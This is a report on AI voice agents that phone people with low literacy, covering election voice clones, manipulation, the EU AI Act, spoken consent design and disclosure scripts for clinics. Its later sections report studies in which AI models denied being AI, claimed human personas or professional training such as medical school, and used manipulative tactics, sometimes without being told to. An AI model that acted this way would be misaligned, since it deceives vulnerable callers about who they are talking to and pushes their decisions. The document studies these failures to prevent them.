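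Few records show what the voters learned about the voice. An article on DesPardes describes one company, The Indian Deepfaker, whose conversational agent identified itself as an AI but spoke in the candidate's voice. That is better than no disclosure, but it gives the listener conflicting information. A woman who knows the voice from rallies and doesn't know the term "AI" will probably believe the candidate is speaking to her. Even a listener who understands that the caller is an AI may enjoy hearing her name in a well-known man's voice.

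A campaign could reply that an authorised clone deceives nobody about the message, since the candidate approved it, just as he might approve a letter that a machine signs. This is a reasonable defence of a clone that reads out his policies, but a weaker one when the call suggests that he has taken an interest in one voter. It fails for the dead politicians whom Indian campaigns also recreated, because they cannot have approved the message.

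Nobody appears to have measured how many votes the calls changed. The nearest real test is from Texas in 2006, when Governor Rick Perry recorded a call supporting a judge he had appointed to the state's supreme court, who was running in a contested Republican primary. Researchers randomly assigned the call, by household or precinct, among 463,529 Republican voters. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* reports that it had no significant effect on turnout or on the judge's margin, although Perry was very popular with these voters. Most of the calls that got through reached an answering machine. A cloned voice that uses the voter's name and answers her questions could well have a larger effect.

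The number of calls doesn't show that they worked. Each call cost about two rupees, so a campaign that changed one vote per thousand calls would pay 2,000 rupees (about $24) for that vote and might consider it a bargain. Nilesh Christopher, a journalist who led coverage of AI in the election, told New Lines that 2024 was a year of "AI experiments" and not yet an AI election. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) argued that campaigns had mostly used AI constructively. A voter whose language campaigns usually neglect may benefit from a call she can understand.

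### What makes persuasion undue

Undue persuasion is close to what Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation. In their account, rational persuasion has an open aim and gives the listener facts and reasons to consider, while manipulation bypasses her reasoning or relies on false information.

They also list tactics that an outsider can look for in a transcript:

- appeals to guilt or to fear
- turning the listener against other people
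- making her doubt her surroundings or her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to do what everyone else does
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden aim and told it not to deceive anyone. A voice agent told only to "get the caller to agree" may therefore use some manipulation that its operator didn't ask for.

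Applying the list takes judgement, because an appeal to fear can be fair. For example, a nurse may frighten a patient by saying, truthfully, that untreated high blood pressure causes strokes. A more useful test is whether the caller would feel tricked and change her mind if someone explained, in words she understood, who was paying for the call, what they wanted from her, what the voice had left out and why it sounded as it did. If she would, the persuasion was undue. A voice that pretends to be a farmer from the next village fails this test, but a warm, clear voice passes easily, since few people mind learning that a clinic chose it so that they could follow the advice.

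An operator can't give that explanation on every call, but it can try it on a few dozen people like its callers before the service opens. Some will object even to honest calls because they dislike being phoned, so the operator should ask what bothers them.

Low literacy raises the standard of care, though it doesn't change what counts as deception. A half-truth that a reader could correct in a minute may be all that a caller with low literacy ever hears on the subject.

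### What the EU bans

The AI Act has banned some AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", if this seriously distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The ban applies even if the operator did not intend the distortion. A related ban covers manipulative and deceptive techniques used on anyone, and also requires significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

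The Act does not name low literacy as a vulnerability. Its preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a social or economic situation. Many people who never went to school are also very poor, and the ban can protect them on that ground. A shopkeeper who cannot read but earns a decent income would have to argue that illiteracy is itself a "social situation". That reading seems natural but is untested.

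The harm threshold excludes much more. The preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on health or finances, which may build up over time, and it allows ordinary lawful advertising. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the bans but do not bind the courts, and the law firm Freshfields stresses that the Commission expects a case-by-case assessment. This ban is unlikely to cover a voice that unfairly talks a poor farmer into overpaying by five euros for a spray, but other EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, might.

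Akbulut and colleagues explain the gap by separating two kinds of harm. Manipulation always wrongs a person by interfering with how she decides, and sometimes also leaves her worse off. The EU ban depends on the second kind of harm.

### A vaccination reminder

Suppose a clinic's AI phones the mother of a toddler whose measles vaccination is due. A neutral call would serve her badly, because measles can kill, the vaccine is safe for almost all children, and she may otherwise hear only rumours. Health ministries use posters and leaflets to persuade people who can read, and hardly anyone considers that improper. If a ministry gave people who can't read only dry announcements, their children would be less well protected. Many parents also forget the visit or put it off, and a friendly but firm reminder helps them do what they already meant to do.

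The cattle vaccination tip in Gujarat was persuasive and still fair. It described the vet's bills, lost milk and delayed farm work that a sick animal brings, and called vaccination simple and cheap. Men who rang back learned which diseases to vaccinate against and when, that the state provided vaccination free, and that they need not worry if they had missed the usual months. The one dubious feature was that they had to pay for a second call to hear this advice. The experiment required this, but a real service should avoid it.

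The clinic's call would become manipulative if the voice invented a deadline, told the mother that every other family in the village had come without knowing whether this was true, or denied side effects when she asked about them. If she would not come after learning that the deadline was false, then the deadline had persuaded her when the reasons for coming should have.

The hardest objection is that a lie might save lives. If a false deadline brought in fifty more children, some of them would escape measles, and the EU ban would probably not apply because the vaccination was good for them. But a mother who discovers the lie may ignore the next call, and the clinic cannot count the children it loses that way. There is also little evidence that lying is necessary. Accurate claims persuaded people about as well as inaccurate ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and Akbulut and colleagues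 found that using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably increase success.

### A loan offer

When a lender's AI calls a farmer whose harvest has failed, it may fairly tell her that she qualifies for a loan, how much she would repay in total and by when, and why other customers found the loan useful. The total in money means more than an interest rate to someone who cannot read the contract.

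The persuasion becomes undue if the lender picked her because its data showed that she was desperate, and the voice then hurried her with an invented deadline or mentioned only the first small instalment. If she is poor and unlikely to be able to repay the loan, this could well meet every condition of the EU ban, since losing her land would be significant harm. The same pressure over a small loan that she repays comfortably would probably not cause enough harm for the ban to apply. A lender with a real short deadline can explain the reason for it and offer to ring again the next morning, after she has talked to her family.

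### A vote appeal

Campaigns exist to persuade, and voters expect them to be one-sided. An AI does nothing wrong if it phones a woman before an election, names the party it speaks for and argues in her own language that the party will repair the village well. The American group that wants to make such calls without consent has a point when it says the calls could reach people campaigns neglect.

The EU ban is a poor fit for most political calls, because voting for one candidate instead of another does not normally harm the voter's health or finances. A call that frightened a voter with a false story about a rival candidate would be manipulative but might well fall outside the ban. A voter given the wrong polling day would lose her chance to vote, and a lawyer could try to argue that this is significant harm, although the preamble is mainly about other kinds.

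A call using a clone of her local politician's voice should face the same test as the other calls. The clone did little harm if his promise about the well would still persuade her once she learned that he had recorded nothing, that a computer had inserted her name from a list, and that he would never hear her answer. But if she was won over because she thought an important man had taken the trouble to ring her, the campaign gained her support through a call he never made.

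## How should the notice and the request for consent be spoken?

The words the operator chooses, how they sound and how long they take to say all affect whether a caller understands a notice or a request for consent. Amazon has published a sample of how its voice assistant, Alexa, asks for permission aloud, and three researchers at King's College London have examined the sample closely.

### Alexa's spoken permission

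Alexa runs "skills", small apps that people use by talking, many of them made by outside developers. When a skill needed a user's address or phone number, the user originally had to grant permission in a smartphone app. In 2021 Amazon began to let developers ask during the conversation instead. In *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) analyse Amazon's own example, in which a user books a taxi through a skill called Ride Hailer.

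The user opens Ride Hailer, an Alexa skill, which asks where she wants to go, and she names the Space Needle. The skill tells her that it needs her name, location and mobile number to find a ride. Alexa's operating system then asks whether she gives Ride Hailer permission to use these details, and tells her to say "I approve" or "no". After she approves, the skill quotes a fare of fifteen dollars and asks whether to book. The skill's explanation and Alexa's question come to 43 words, or about twenty seconds of speech.

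When Alexa asks a woman booking a taxi for permission to share her phone number, she has eight seconds to answer before it prompts her again. According to Seymour, Coté and Such's *Consent on the Fly* (2022), the prompt doesn't normally end the conversation, but people learn from it to reply quickly. Eight seconds is a short time to decide who should have your phone number, even though it is a long silence in conversation. The question also comes after she has named her destination, so if she refuses, she will probably have to start again with another taxi service. A farmer who has just described the caterpillars on her crop to an AI is in a similar position if it asks for permission before it answers.

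The dialogue names the skill and the three kinds of information, but not the company behind the skill. It relies on the skill to explain truthfully how that information will be used. According to Amazon's *Voice-Forward Consent API Reference*, developers can request the details of either the account holder or the person speaking, but the sample question doesn't tell the user which, and families who share a phone would need to know.

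When Seymour and colleagues wrote, users could agree by voice but could withdraw their consent only through the app. People who grant a permission in the app see the list where they can later switch that permission off, but someone who agrees aloud may never learn that the list exists. Someone who can't read would also struggle to use it.

She also can't tell the developer's words from Amazon's, because both come in the same voice. She may assume that Amazon vouches for everything she hears, and a dishonest developer could imitate the permission question without involving Amazon. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2026) reports this confusion in interviews with five older adults who were learning to use voice devices. The participants struggled to tell built-in functions from outside apps and didn't know who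 could access their data. They worried little at first but raised more concerns once the interviewers showed them cards based on their own use of the device. The same problem arises by phone when a voice gives a clinic's name but another company runs it.

Seymour and colleagues reached these four criticisms by comparing the dialogue with privacy law and earlier research. They didn't test the dialogue on users, so the paper can't show how many people misunderstand it.

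### What eight experts recommended

In a 2023 study, Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts to rate 41 statements about spoken consent, which the researchers had drawn from the GDPR, academic research and ethics guidelines. The experts rated each statement on its relevance, how easily a company could act on it and how usable the result would be. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, read one another's anonymous comments and may then change their answers.

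Seven statements scored very highly on all three. Five of them concern the conversation itself:

- The request for consent should be clearly distinct from the rest of the skill, for example in a different voice.
- The user should have to agree with a clear statement.
- She should hear how to withdraw.
- She should hear whether the company will use the data to track her.
- A spoken command should end the skill's access to her data.

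The other two would make developers publish privacy policies and make platforms check that the links to them work. A caller who can't read the policy gains little from either.

The experts mostly imagined a short spoken request backed by a written policy, because a spoken notice that met every legal requirement would be too long to use. They agreed that the purpose of collecting data was relevant, but not on whether users should always hear it. They also disagreed about naming the company legally responsible for the data, and one suggested that telling people who will have access might be more useful. Leaving the purpose to a document is reasonable for someone with a smartphone, but a caller with a basic phone and little schooling has only the spoken notice, so it has to include the purpose and who will hear the recording.

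The experts also disagreed about using metaphors. One thought them unnecessary because data privacy is straightforward, and others replied that it is straightforward only to experts. The first then accepted that a good metaphor might help, but worried that companies would use metaphors to obscure the truth. A clinic could, for example, compare a recording to the notes a nurse writes in a patient's book. Most patients would understand the comparison, but it could mislead them, because the book stays in the clinic while a recording may go to a company in another country.

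They cautiously favoured letting users ask questions about their data, provided the assistant could answer accurately. They saw little use in asking for consent again on later visits, since people would find it annoying and start to ignore it. That objection is weaker on a shared phone, where the next caller may be someone else.

Seymour and colleagues make six longer-term recommendations, including that a skill should tell users at the outset if it cannot work without their data. They also want platforms to take more responsibility for the skills they host. They propose letting people hand routine decisions to a third party such as a consumer group, although the GDPR makes this difficult. A farmers' cooperative might make such decisions for members who can't study each service's terms.

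Earlier research suggests that a distinct voice, though recommended, may make people think a second assistant is speaking, as Seymour and colleagues warned in their 2022 paper. If a clinic used a nurse's recorded voice for the notice and a synthetic voice for the rest, some patients might think the nurse was still listening. A second voice makes most sense when a second organisation wants permission and the voice names that organisation. The study did not test any of these ideas on users.

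### What Alexa does now

Amazon still publishes its instructions for spoken consent, which it last updated in March 2022. The eight-second limit remains, and the instructions describe no spoken command for withdrawing consent. The developer receives one of four results: the user agreed, refused, didn't answer in time, or has to go to the app. Users have to go to the app if, for example, Alexa can't recognise their voice, a case that Amazon's *Tutorial* has developers test. Phone operators could copy Alexa's practice of recording silence separately from refusal, which lets a developer see how many people never answered.

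Alexa+, a newer version of the assistant, books taxis differently. According to Amazon's *About Ride Booking with Alexa+*, the user asks for a ride, answers follow-up questions and chooses a ride company, which then receives the request. Each person with a profile on a shared Amazon account can link a separate ride account. In *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, Mehrotra (July 2026) reported that Amazon was also introducing a wallet for paying for bookings by voice. Choosing a company by name makes it clearer that another company is involved besides Amazon. But if the user linked the accounts months ago, she may hear nothing during the booking about what information the company receives.

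### Words, tones and robotic voices

An operator can tell callers about the AI in a plain sentence, repeat it later, play a special sound, or make the voice itself sound artificial. China allows the first three for AI-generated audio, since the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* accept a spoken label or a rhythm at the start, middle or end. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, gives the details. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes an English translation, explains that such mandatory standards have almost the authority of law.

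A spoken label must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", along with "generated" or "synthesised". The voice must speak it at normal speed, which the standard defines as 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. The shortest label with the full term for artificial intelligence has six characters, so it would take two to three seconds. For voice assistants and automated customer service, "start" and "end" refer to a single round of interaction, which seems to mean each exchange. Labelling every exchange in a call with ten exchanges would take 20 to 30 seconds.

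Instead of words, a company may use sounds in the rhythm of the Morse code for "AI" (short, long, short, short). The standard requires the rhythm to be clear and distinguishable but sets no pitch, volume or duration.

The rhythm is quick and works in any language, but callers have to learn what it means. Few people know Morse code, and phones already beep for a low battery, a waiting call or the start of a voicemail message. Pictures have a similar problem. When the EU tested its icons for AI-generated content, labels with text did better than icons alone, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*. For audio, the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content calls for a spoken disclaimer in plain language, with reminders in longer recordings, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*.

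A sound could still be a useful reminder if a sentence first explains it, such as "When you hear this sound, a computer is talking." A patient would then hear a brief sound before each answer instead of another sentence. This combination seems worth testing, particularly with people who join a call late because someone else picked up the phone.

Spoken reminders take up listeners' time. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) asked sighted and blind people how they wanted to learn that a video was AI-generated. One sighted participant preferred a visual label because an audio label would make the video longer. Participants also suggested building the information into the content. A voice agent can do this in a sentence that the caller needs anyway. For example, "I am a computer and cannot see your rash, so please show it to a nurse" reminds the caller that she is talking to a computer and explains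 why she should see a nurse.

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that companies put every AI voice through a ring modulator. This audio effect, used for the Daleks in *Doctor Who*, multiplies the voice by a steady low tone, which makes its loudness flutter many times a second. They suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect strength of at least 20%.

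The main advantage of this idea is that the signal lasts as long as the voice does. A caller who missed the greeting would still hear it within a second of speech, in any language. Schneier and Raghavan say the effect leaves speech intelligible, but they provide audio samples and no listening test. One reader with slightly poor hearing who played the samples found the strongest almost too garbled to understand, and other readers thought the samples sounded like a bad connection.

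A handful of online comments is weak evidence, but the comparison with a bad connection is a serious objection because callers may blame the phone network for a robotic sound. People also associate that sound with robots largely because of film and television, so a farmer who has seen little science fiction might hear only an unpleasant voice that is hard to follow.

One reader suggested making AI voices flat and dull instead. This would not be reliable either, because Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners mistook monotone human recordings for AI. A company can also leave such effects out. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes this objection to any cue that companies add around an AI model, and notes that people may ignore the cues that remain. Schneier and Raghavan accept that criminals won't use the modulator, and expect it to work mainly on large companies' AI voices.

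A plain sentence is the best choice for callers with little schooling, with reminders in the useful parts of the conversation. Callers only need to know the words to understand it, and the operator can choose familiar ones.

### Prompts, menus and keys

Research on interactive voice response (IVR) offers some guidance on phrasing the rest of the call. In *Adaptation of a mobile phone health survey for risk factors*, Torres-Quintero, Vega and colleagues (2020) studied what people in and around Bogotá, Colombia, wanted from an automated health survey. In 2017 they held group discussions with 54 people and had another 34 try a survey on their own phones. They also interviewed seven experts.

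Participants wanted short, simply worded questions with practical examples and a few easy-to-remember answers. Most thought a survey should take no more than five to ten minutes, and some wanted to hear at the start how many questions there would be. They preferred a firm, friendly voice that paused and didn't sound "robotic", which is another argument against altering the AI's voice with a ring modulator.

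Fear of fraud was common. One woman said her husband got a call from someone who claimed to be from his bank and then asked for card numbers and passcodes. Even a promise of free phone credit made people suspicious, because criminals offer prizes too. The experts recommended explaining how the survey got the person's number, what the survey was for, that the call was free and that the person would not be asked for financial information. At ten words each, those four points would take twenty seconds at a slow pace of 120 words a minute. Participants also wanted a website or email address where they could check that the survey was genuine. Someone who can't read needs another way to check, such as hanging up and ringing the clinic herself, or asking a health worker she knows.

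These are preferences, and Torres-Quintero and colleagues didn't test whether a survey that followed them was easier to understand. The people who tried the survey were also a poor match for callers with low literacy. Twenty of the 34 were aged 18 to 25, and only four had an elementary education or less.

Offering few answers suits a spoken menu, because callers have to remember the options while they listen. Three menus of five options take 45 seconds if each option takes three seconds to read out. A voice agent can avoid most menus by letting the caller say what she wants, and a request for consent needs only one question with two answers.

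Callers should be able to give those answers by voice or by key, since some people can't use a keypad during a call and speech software often mishears farmers. If the system can't make out an answer, it should ask again or offer to connect the caller to a person, and it should never assume a "yes".

The operator must also find a local term for the AI. "Machine" may suggest an answering machine, "robot" a toy or a metal body, and "computer" something that never makes mistakes. The operator could play several versions of the notice to a few dozen likely callers and ask each who or what is talking.

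### A script for a health call

Suppose a clinic wants to know how a patient is getting on with her new blood pressure tablets. She reads very little and shares a phone with her family. The clinic's AI will ask her three questions and, with her permission, record the answers for a nurse.

The script below assumes a speaking rate of 120 words a minute. "Trial" means experiments support the technique, and "expert" means experts recommended it in the studies by Seymour and colleagues or Torres-Quintero and colleagues. Lines marked "neither" rest on law, callers' wishes or common sense.

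| Line | What the patient hears | Words | Seconds | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is calling | "Hello. This is Lakeside Clinic calling." | 6 | 3 | Neither |
| 2. A machine | "You are talking to a computer, not a person. No nurse is listening now." | 14 | 7 | Neither |
| 3. The right person | "Am I speaking to Mary Phiri?" | 6 | 3 | Neither |
| 4. One purpose | "The nurse wants to know how you are doing on your new tablets. I have three short questions." | 18 | 9 | Expert |
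| 5. The recording | "If you agree, I will record your answers, and only the clinic's nurses will hear them." | 16 | 8 | Expert, but opinion was divided |
| 6. Refusal without loss | "You can say no. The clinic will still treat you the same." | 12 | 6 | Expert |
| 7. Reaching a person | "To talk to a person, say 'nurse' or press zero at any time." | 13 | 6.5 | Expert |
| 8. Teach-back | "I want to check that I was clear. In your own words, who will hear your answers?" | 17 | 8.5 | Trial, mostly with human staff |
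| 9. Teach-back | "And what happens if you say no?" | 7 | 3.5 | Trial, mostly with human staff |
| 10. Permission | "May I record your answers for the nurse? Say yes or press one. Say no or press two." | 18 | 9 | Expert |
| 11. If she agrees | "Thank you. Say 'stop' to end. To delete the recording later, call this number." | 14 | 7 | Expert |
| 12. If she refuses | "That is fine. A nurse will ask you at your next visit. Goodbye." | 13 | 6.5 | Neither |
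| 13. After the questions | "You were talking to a computer. A nurse will listen to your answers by Friday." | 15 | 7.5 | Neither |

The patient learns in the first ten seconds that a computer is calling. The ten lines up to the request for permission total 127 words and take about 64 seconds to say. Her four replies might take another 16 seconds. A system that needs five seconds to respond to each reply would add 20, so she would decide after about a minute and 40 seconds.

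The full script is long for someone who is cooking. Dropping the teach-back questions could save 12 seconds of speech and the time for two replies, but they are the only lines supported by trials, and those trials rarely involved a phone. No trials support the sentence that tells her she is talking to a computer. A better way to save time is to use a shorter script for simpler calls. If the clinic doesn't record the call, an appointment reminder needs only the first three lines, the message, and the way to reach a person.

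*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) provides a recent precedent for checking what people have understood about a voice agent. Researchers told older adults before their first session that the assistant was neither a human nor a medical professional, and that only the research team could access their data. Comprehension checks then confirmed that they had understood. The study didn't compare different notices, so it can't show that this wording was better than another. Participants also filled in online surveys, which suggests that they could read fairly well.

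If the patient answers the question in line 8 with "You will, nurse", she has misunderstood both who will hear the recording and what she is talking to. The AI should correct her briefly and ask again. After a second wrong answer, it should stop asking, put her through to a nurse and record nothing. Staff should listen to a sample of the calls, with the patients' permission, to check whether the AI judges these answers correctly.

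If the patient says nothing at line 10, the AI should repeat the question once. If she stays silent, the AI should treat this as a refusal but log it as silence, so that the clinic can tell whether many patients are confused. No trial shows how long the AI should wait, though Alexa's eight seconds seems short for someone holding both a phone and a child.

Lines 1 to 7, apart from the patient's name, can be a fixed recording so that the language model can't reword them. They can use the same voice as the rest of the call because only the clinic is speaking. But line 5 is true only if the company that supplies the AI keeps no copy. If that company wants recordings to improve its software, it should ask separately after the three health questions, when the patient has nothing to lose by refusing. Using a different voice for that request and naming the company might help her notice that it doesn't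 come from the clinic.

The promise in line 6 also has to be true, so a nurse follows up with patients who refuse. Line 11 lets the patient withdraw the same way she agreed. She can redial the last number on her phone without reading it, but the call should be free, and the person or system that answers must be able to delete the recording when she asks aloud. If a relative answers the AI's call and passes her the phone, the AI should start again from line 1, since she hasn't heard the notice.

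These timings apply only to English. A single Luganda word can express what takes several words in English, so a translation may have far fewer words and take just as long to say. The clinic should have a local speaker record the script, time the recording, and play it to people like its patients before the first real call.

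## How should the AI behave during the rest of the call?

A patient can miss even a well-worded opening notice, or forget it once the AI is asking kindly about her dizziness. Whether she knows she is talking to a computer then depends on what the AI says later in the call.

### "Are you a person?"

If a patient asks directly whether she is talking to a person, the AI should tell her that it is a computer. The answer takes about two seconds, and a clinic has no good reason to give a different one, though companies have not always agreed.

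In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience a recording of Google Duplex, an AI that made bookings by phone, reserving a haircut. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the woman at the salon gave no sign of knowing that she was talking to a machine. Critics objected that Google had fooled her, and within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. She never asked whether the caller was a person, so the recording doesn't show how Duplex would have answered.

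In 2024, WIRED asked a commercial phone bot from Bland AI whether it was human, and the bot said it was. Accounts differ on how much encouragement it needed. NDTV's *Popular AI Chatbot Lies And Pretends To Be Human, Researchers Raise Concern* reports that the bot could lie without any instruction to do so. GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* reports that WIRED manipulated it into lying, including while it played an assistant taking notes for a doctor's office. The notes to WIRED's podcast, *The Blurred Reality of Human-Washing*, describe the bot as easily tricked.

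An honest clinic can choose not to instruct its bot to lie, but if the bot also lies because it is playing a receptionist, the clinic could deceive patients without meaning to.

A reader of Schneier on Security proposed making it a crime to deploy an AI that lies when someone asks whether it is one. The reader would accept an accurate description of a mixed arrangement, such as an AI with a human monitoring the conversation. Many phone lines need an answer like that. If a patient asks whether they are talking to a person, "I am a computer, but a nurse will listen to this later" gives them more information than "no".

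### What the developers' rules allow

Most operators rent a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose rules limit how they may use it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans bots that claim to be human, except in clearly disclosed fiction and satire. A business whose AI talks to the public must disclose the AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A basic phone has no interface for showing this notice, so the disclosure must come at the start of the call. The policy also forbids mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin.

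The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives them a similar rule. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A clinic could call its assistant Grace, but if a patient sincerely asked, Grace would still have to say it was a computer.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer (the business that builds the service) and then those from the user. A clinic's instruction therefore normally outranks a patient's request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the fixed rules as a relatively small set, alongside many defaults that businesses or users can change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an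 August 2026 update to the Spec added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how models should handle false premises.

OpenAI defends the wide latitude it gives businesses with two arguments that depend on customers being able to go elsewhere. The first is that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. The second is that people who want transparency about the rules can always use OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. A farmer with a keypad phone and one free advice line in her language has no competitor to switch to, and she may not know that ChatGPT exists.

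Models also don't always follow written rules. OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec and found 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover the whole document, so they don't show how often a model tells the truth about being an AI.

### What models answer when asked

A model's instructions strongly affect whether it admits to being an AI. For *Disclosure By Design*, researchers mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute asked six models in text whether they were AIs, using 20 versions of the question, and asked two of them by voice as well. They counted vague or evasive answers as failures. When told simply to be a helpful assistant, most models nearly always disclosed. When given a human character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most of the text models disclosed less than half the time. When forbidden to disclose, every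 text model did so less than 1.5% of the time.

Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to instructions that forbade disclosure left the disclosure rate below 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text, while the other voice model, made by Hume, showed no consistent pattern. All the questions were in English and each conversation had only one exchange, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would answer a caller who asks in Luganda five minutes into a call.

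Pleading with a model may not help either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models instructed to keep up a human persona. The researchers asked each model five questions, 20 times each. These included a plain "Are you a bot?" and one saying that the person was not comfortable talking to an AI posing as a human. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

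Those models are now old, but more recent tests are not reassuring. *Is This a Bot?* (Wynne, 2026), a workshop paper, found that all eight flagship models tested obeyed an operator's instruction to conceal that they were AI. Seven claimed to be human without any instruction when the task rewarded it. This is worrying for ordinary phone services, because an operator creates that kind of reward by telling its AI to get as many patients as possible to confirm their appointments. *RealityTest* (2026) compared 17 text models and six speech models, using questions from real people in several languages, and found that disclosure rates varied significantly.

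An operator can also cause the problem by giving its AI a profession. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 freely downloadable models four questions about the source and limits of their expertise. When given no role, or the role of an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When given a profession, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average, ranging from 60.1% as a financial adviser to 24.0% as a neurosurgeon. When asked how they had gained their knowledge as a neurosurgeon, the models mentioned AI in only 3.8% of answers, and some described going to medical school.

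Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", and a direct question might have produced more honest answers. The instructions also described a human career, including 25 years of experience for the neurosurgeon, and a clinic doesn't need to do that. Still, a patient is perhaps more likely to ask a voice where it trained than whether it is artificial.

Diep also found that adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure by the neurosurgeon from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. An operator should use the specific instruction and leave out any human biography, but that isn't enough, because a third of the answers still failed to disclose. A separate program could detect the question and play a fixed recording, "You are talking to a computer." It would have to recognise the many ways people ask, including "Whose daughter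 are you?" Staff should test it by ringing the finished service in every language it offers.

### When the caller says "doctor"

*Disclosure By Design* acknowledges that disclosure on request cannot help callers who never think to ask. The paper also distinguishes questions about a role from questions about being human, so an AI may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" That works for someone who knows that software can tutor. But to a patient who has only ever met human nurses, "Are you the nurse?" means the same as "Are you a person?", so the AI should answer no.

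More often the caller reveals in passing that she thinks the AI is a person. She calls it "doctor" or "my child", blesses it, or asks where it lives. The AI could correct her at once, wait until she has a decision to make, or say nothing unless the mistake affects something.

If a caller seems to think she is talking to a doctor, the AI should correct her at once, because she may be about to say something she would not tell a computer. Saying "I am a computer, not a doctor" takes less than four seconds. The European Commission's guidelines require disclosure when the conversation suggests that someone is confused.

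An AI might wait to correct a caller who mistakes it for a doctor, mainly to be kind and to help her remember the correction. A woman describing a miscarriage may feel foolish if the AI interrupts to tell her that it is a machine, and she may stop before she has said what a nurse needs to know. If the AI tells her just before she decides whether to take a tablet, the fact will be fresh in her mind when she needs it. But waiting means that she decides to talk about the miscarriage while believing that she is talking to a doctor.

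If a caller seems to think the AI is human, there are good reasons for it to stay silent unless something depends on the mistake. In many places older people call any younger person "my child", so a caller who says this to the AI may be speaking from habit. *Disclosure By Design* cites earlier research in which people were polite even to crude synthetic voices. Constant correction would then insult callers who had understood that they were talking to an AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec* applies a similar test to uncertainty, under which a model should mention its doubts whenever they should influence what the user does. The weakness of this approach is that the AI, or the company that instructs it, has to judge what matters to the caller, and a lender might decide that the mistake never matters.

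No study appears to have compared these approaches, but the four remarks probably need different treatment. If the caller says "Doctor", the AI should correct her immediately, because the title gives it an authority it lacks, and add something useful: "I am a computer, not a doctor, but a nurse can look at the swelling tomorrow." If she says "my child", the correction can wait until she next has a decision to make, unless she says something else that suggests she mistakes the AI for a person. The AI can answer a blessing with "thank you", but if she blesses its children, it should explain that it has none because it is a computer.

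If the caller asks where the AI lives, it should answer truthfully straight away. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), a paper on how AI should converse, argues that a model should not use language suggesting it can act physically. "I live near the market" would break that rule and be a lie. The caller may have a practical reason for asking, such as wanting to visit or to know whether the AI knows her soil. The AI could say, "I am a computer, so I do not live anywhere, but the clinic is beside the market," which answers both the question and the likely reason for it.

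### A polite yes, a relative and a child

A caller who thinks the voice belongs to a kind young nurse may agree to something because refusing feels rude. The AI can make refusal easier by asking a question that "yes" alone doesn't answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has the model explain what information it will send, and to whom, before a sensitive or irreversible step. On the phone, the AI might say, "I can tell the pharmacy your name and your tablets. Shall I do it now, or would you like to ask the nurse first?"

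When the AI offers two options, the second has to let the person refuse. "Would Thursday or Friday suit you?" is an old sales technique that doesn't give a woman the option of not coming at all. If she replies, "Whatever you think best, my child," the AI should not treat that as permission. She has left the decision to someone she thinks is a person, so the AI needs to tell her that it isn't one before asking again.

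On a shared phone, the AI shouldn't mention a previous question or a diagnosis until it knows who is there, because "How are you getting on with the HIV tablets?" could reveal to a husband something his wife had kept from him. Asking for a name offers only weak protection, since relatives know each other's names. Recognising callers by their voices would be more reliable, but the operator would have to store a voice profile of each caller and ask for separate permission to do so.

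A son who speaks for his mother may be a great help, particularly if she has trouble hearing. He can pass on her questions and repeat the answers, but she should be the one who gives permission to record her or share her details. If he won't put her on the phone, the AI can answer general questions and offer to call another time.

The person speaking to the AI will sometimes be a child. *An Honest Conversation* (Reitmaier, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) describes a public voice service in Mumbai where about 61% of the questions sent to human helpers came from children. Shopkeepers explained that when a parent went out, they took the family's shared phone with them, which left the children without internet access.

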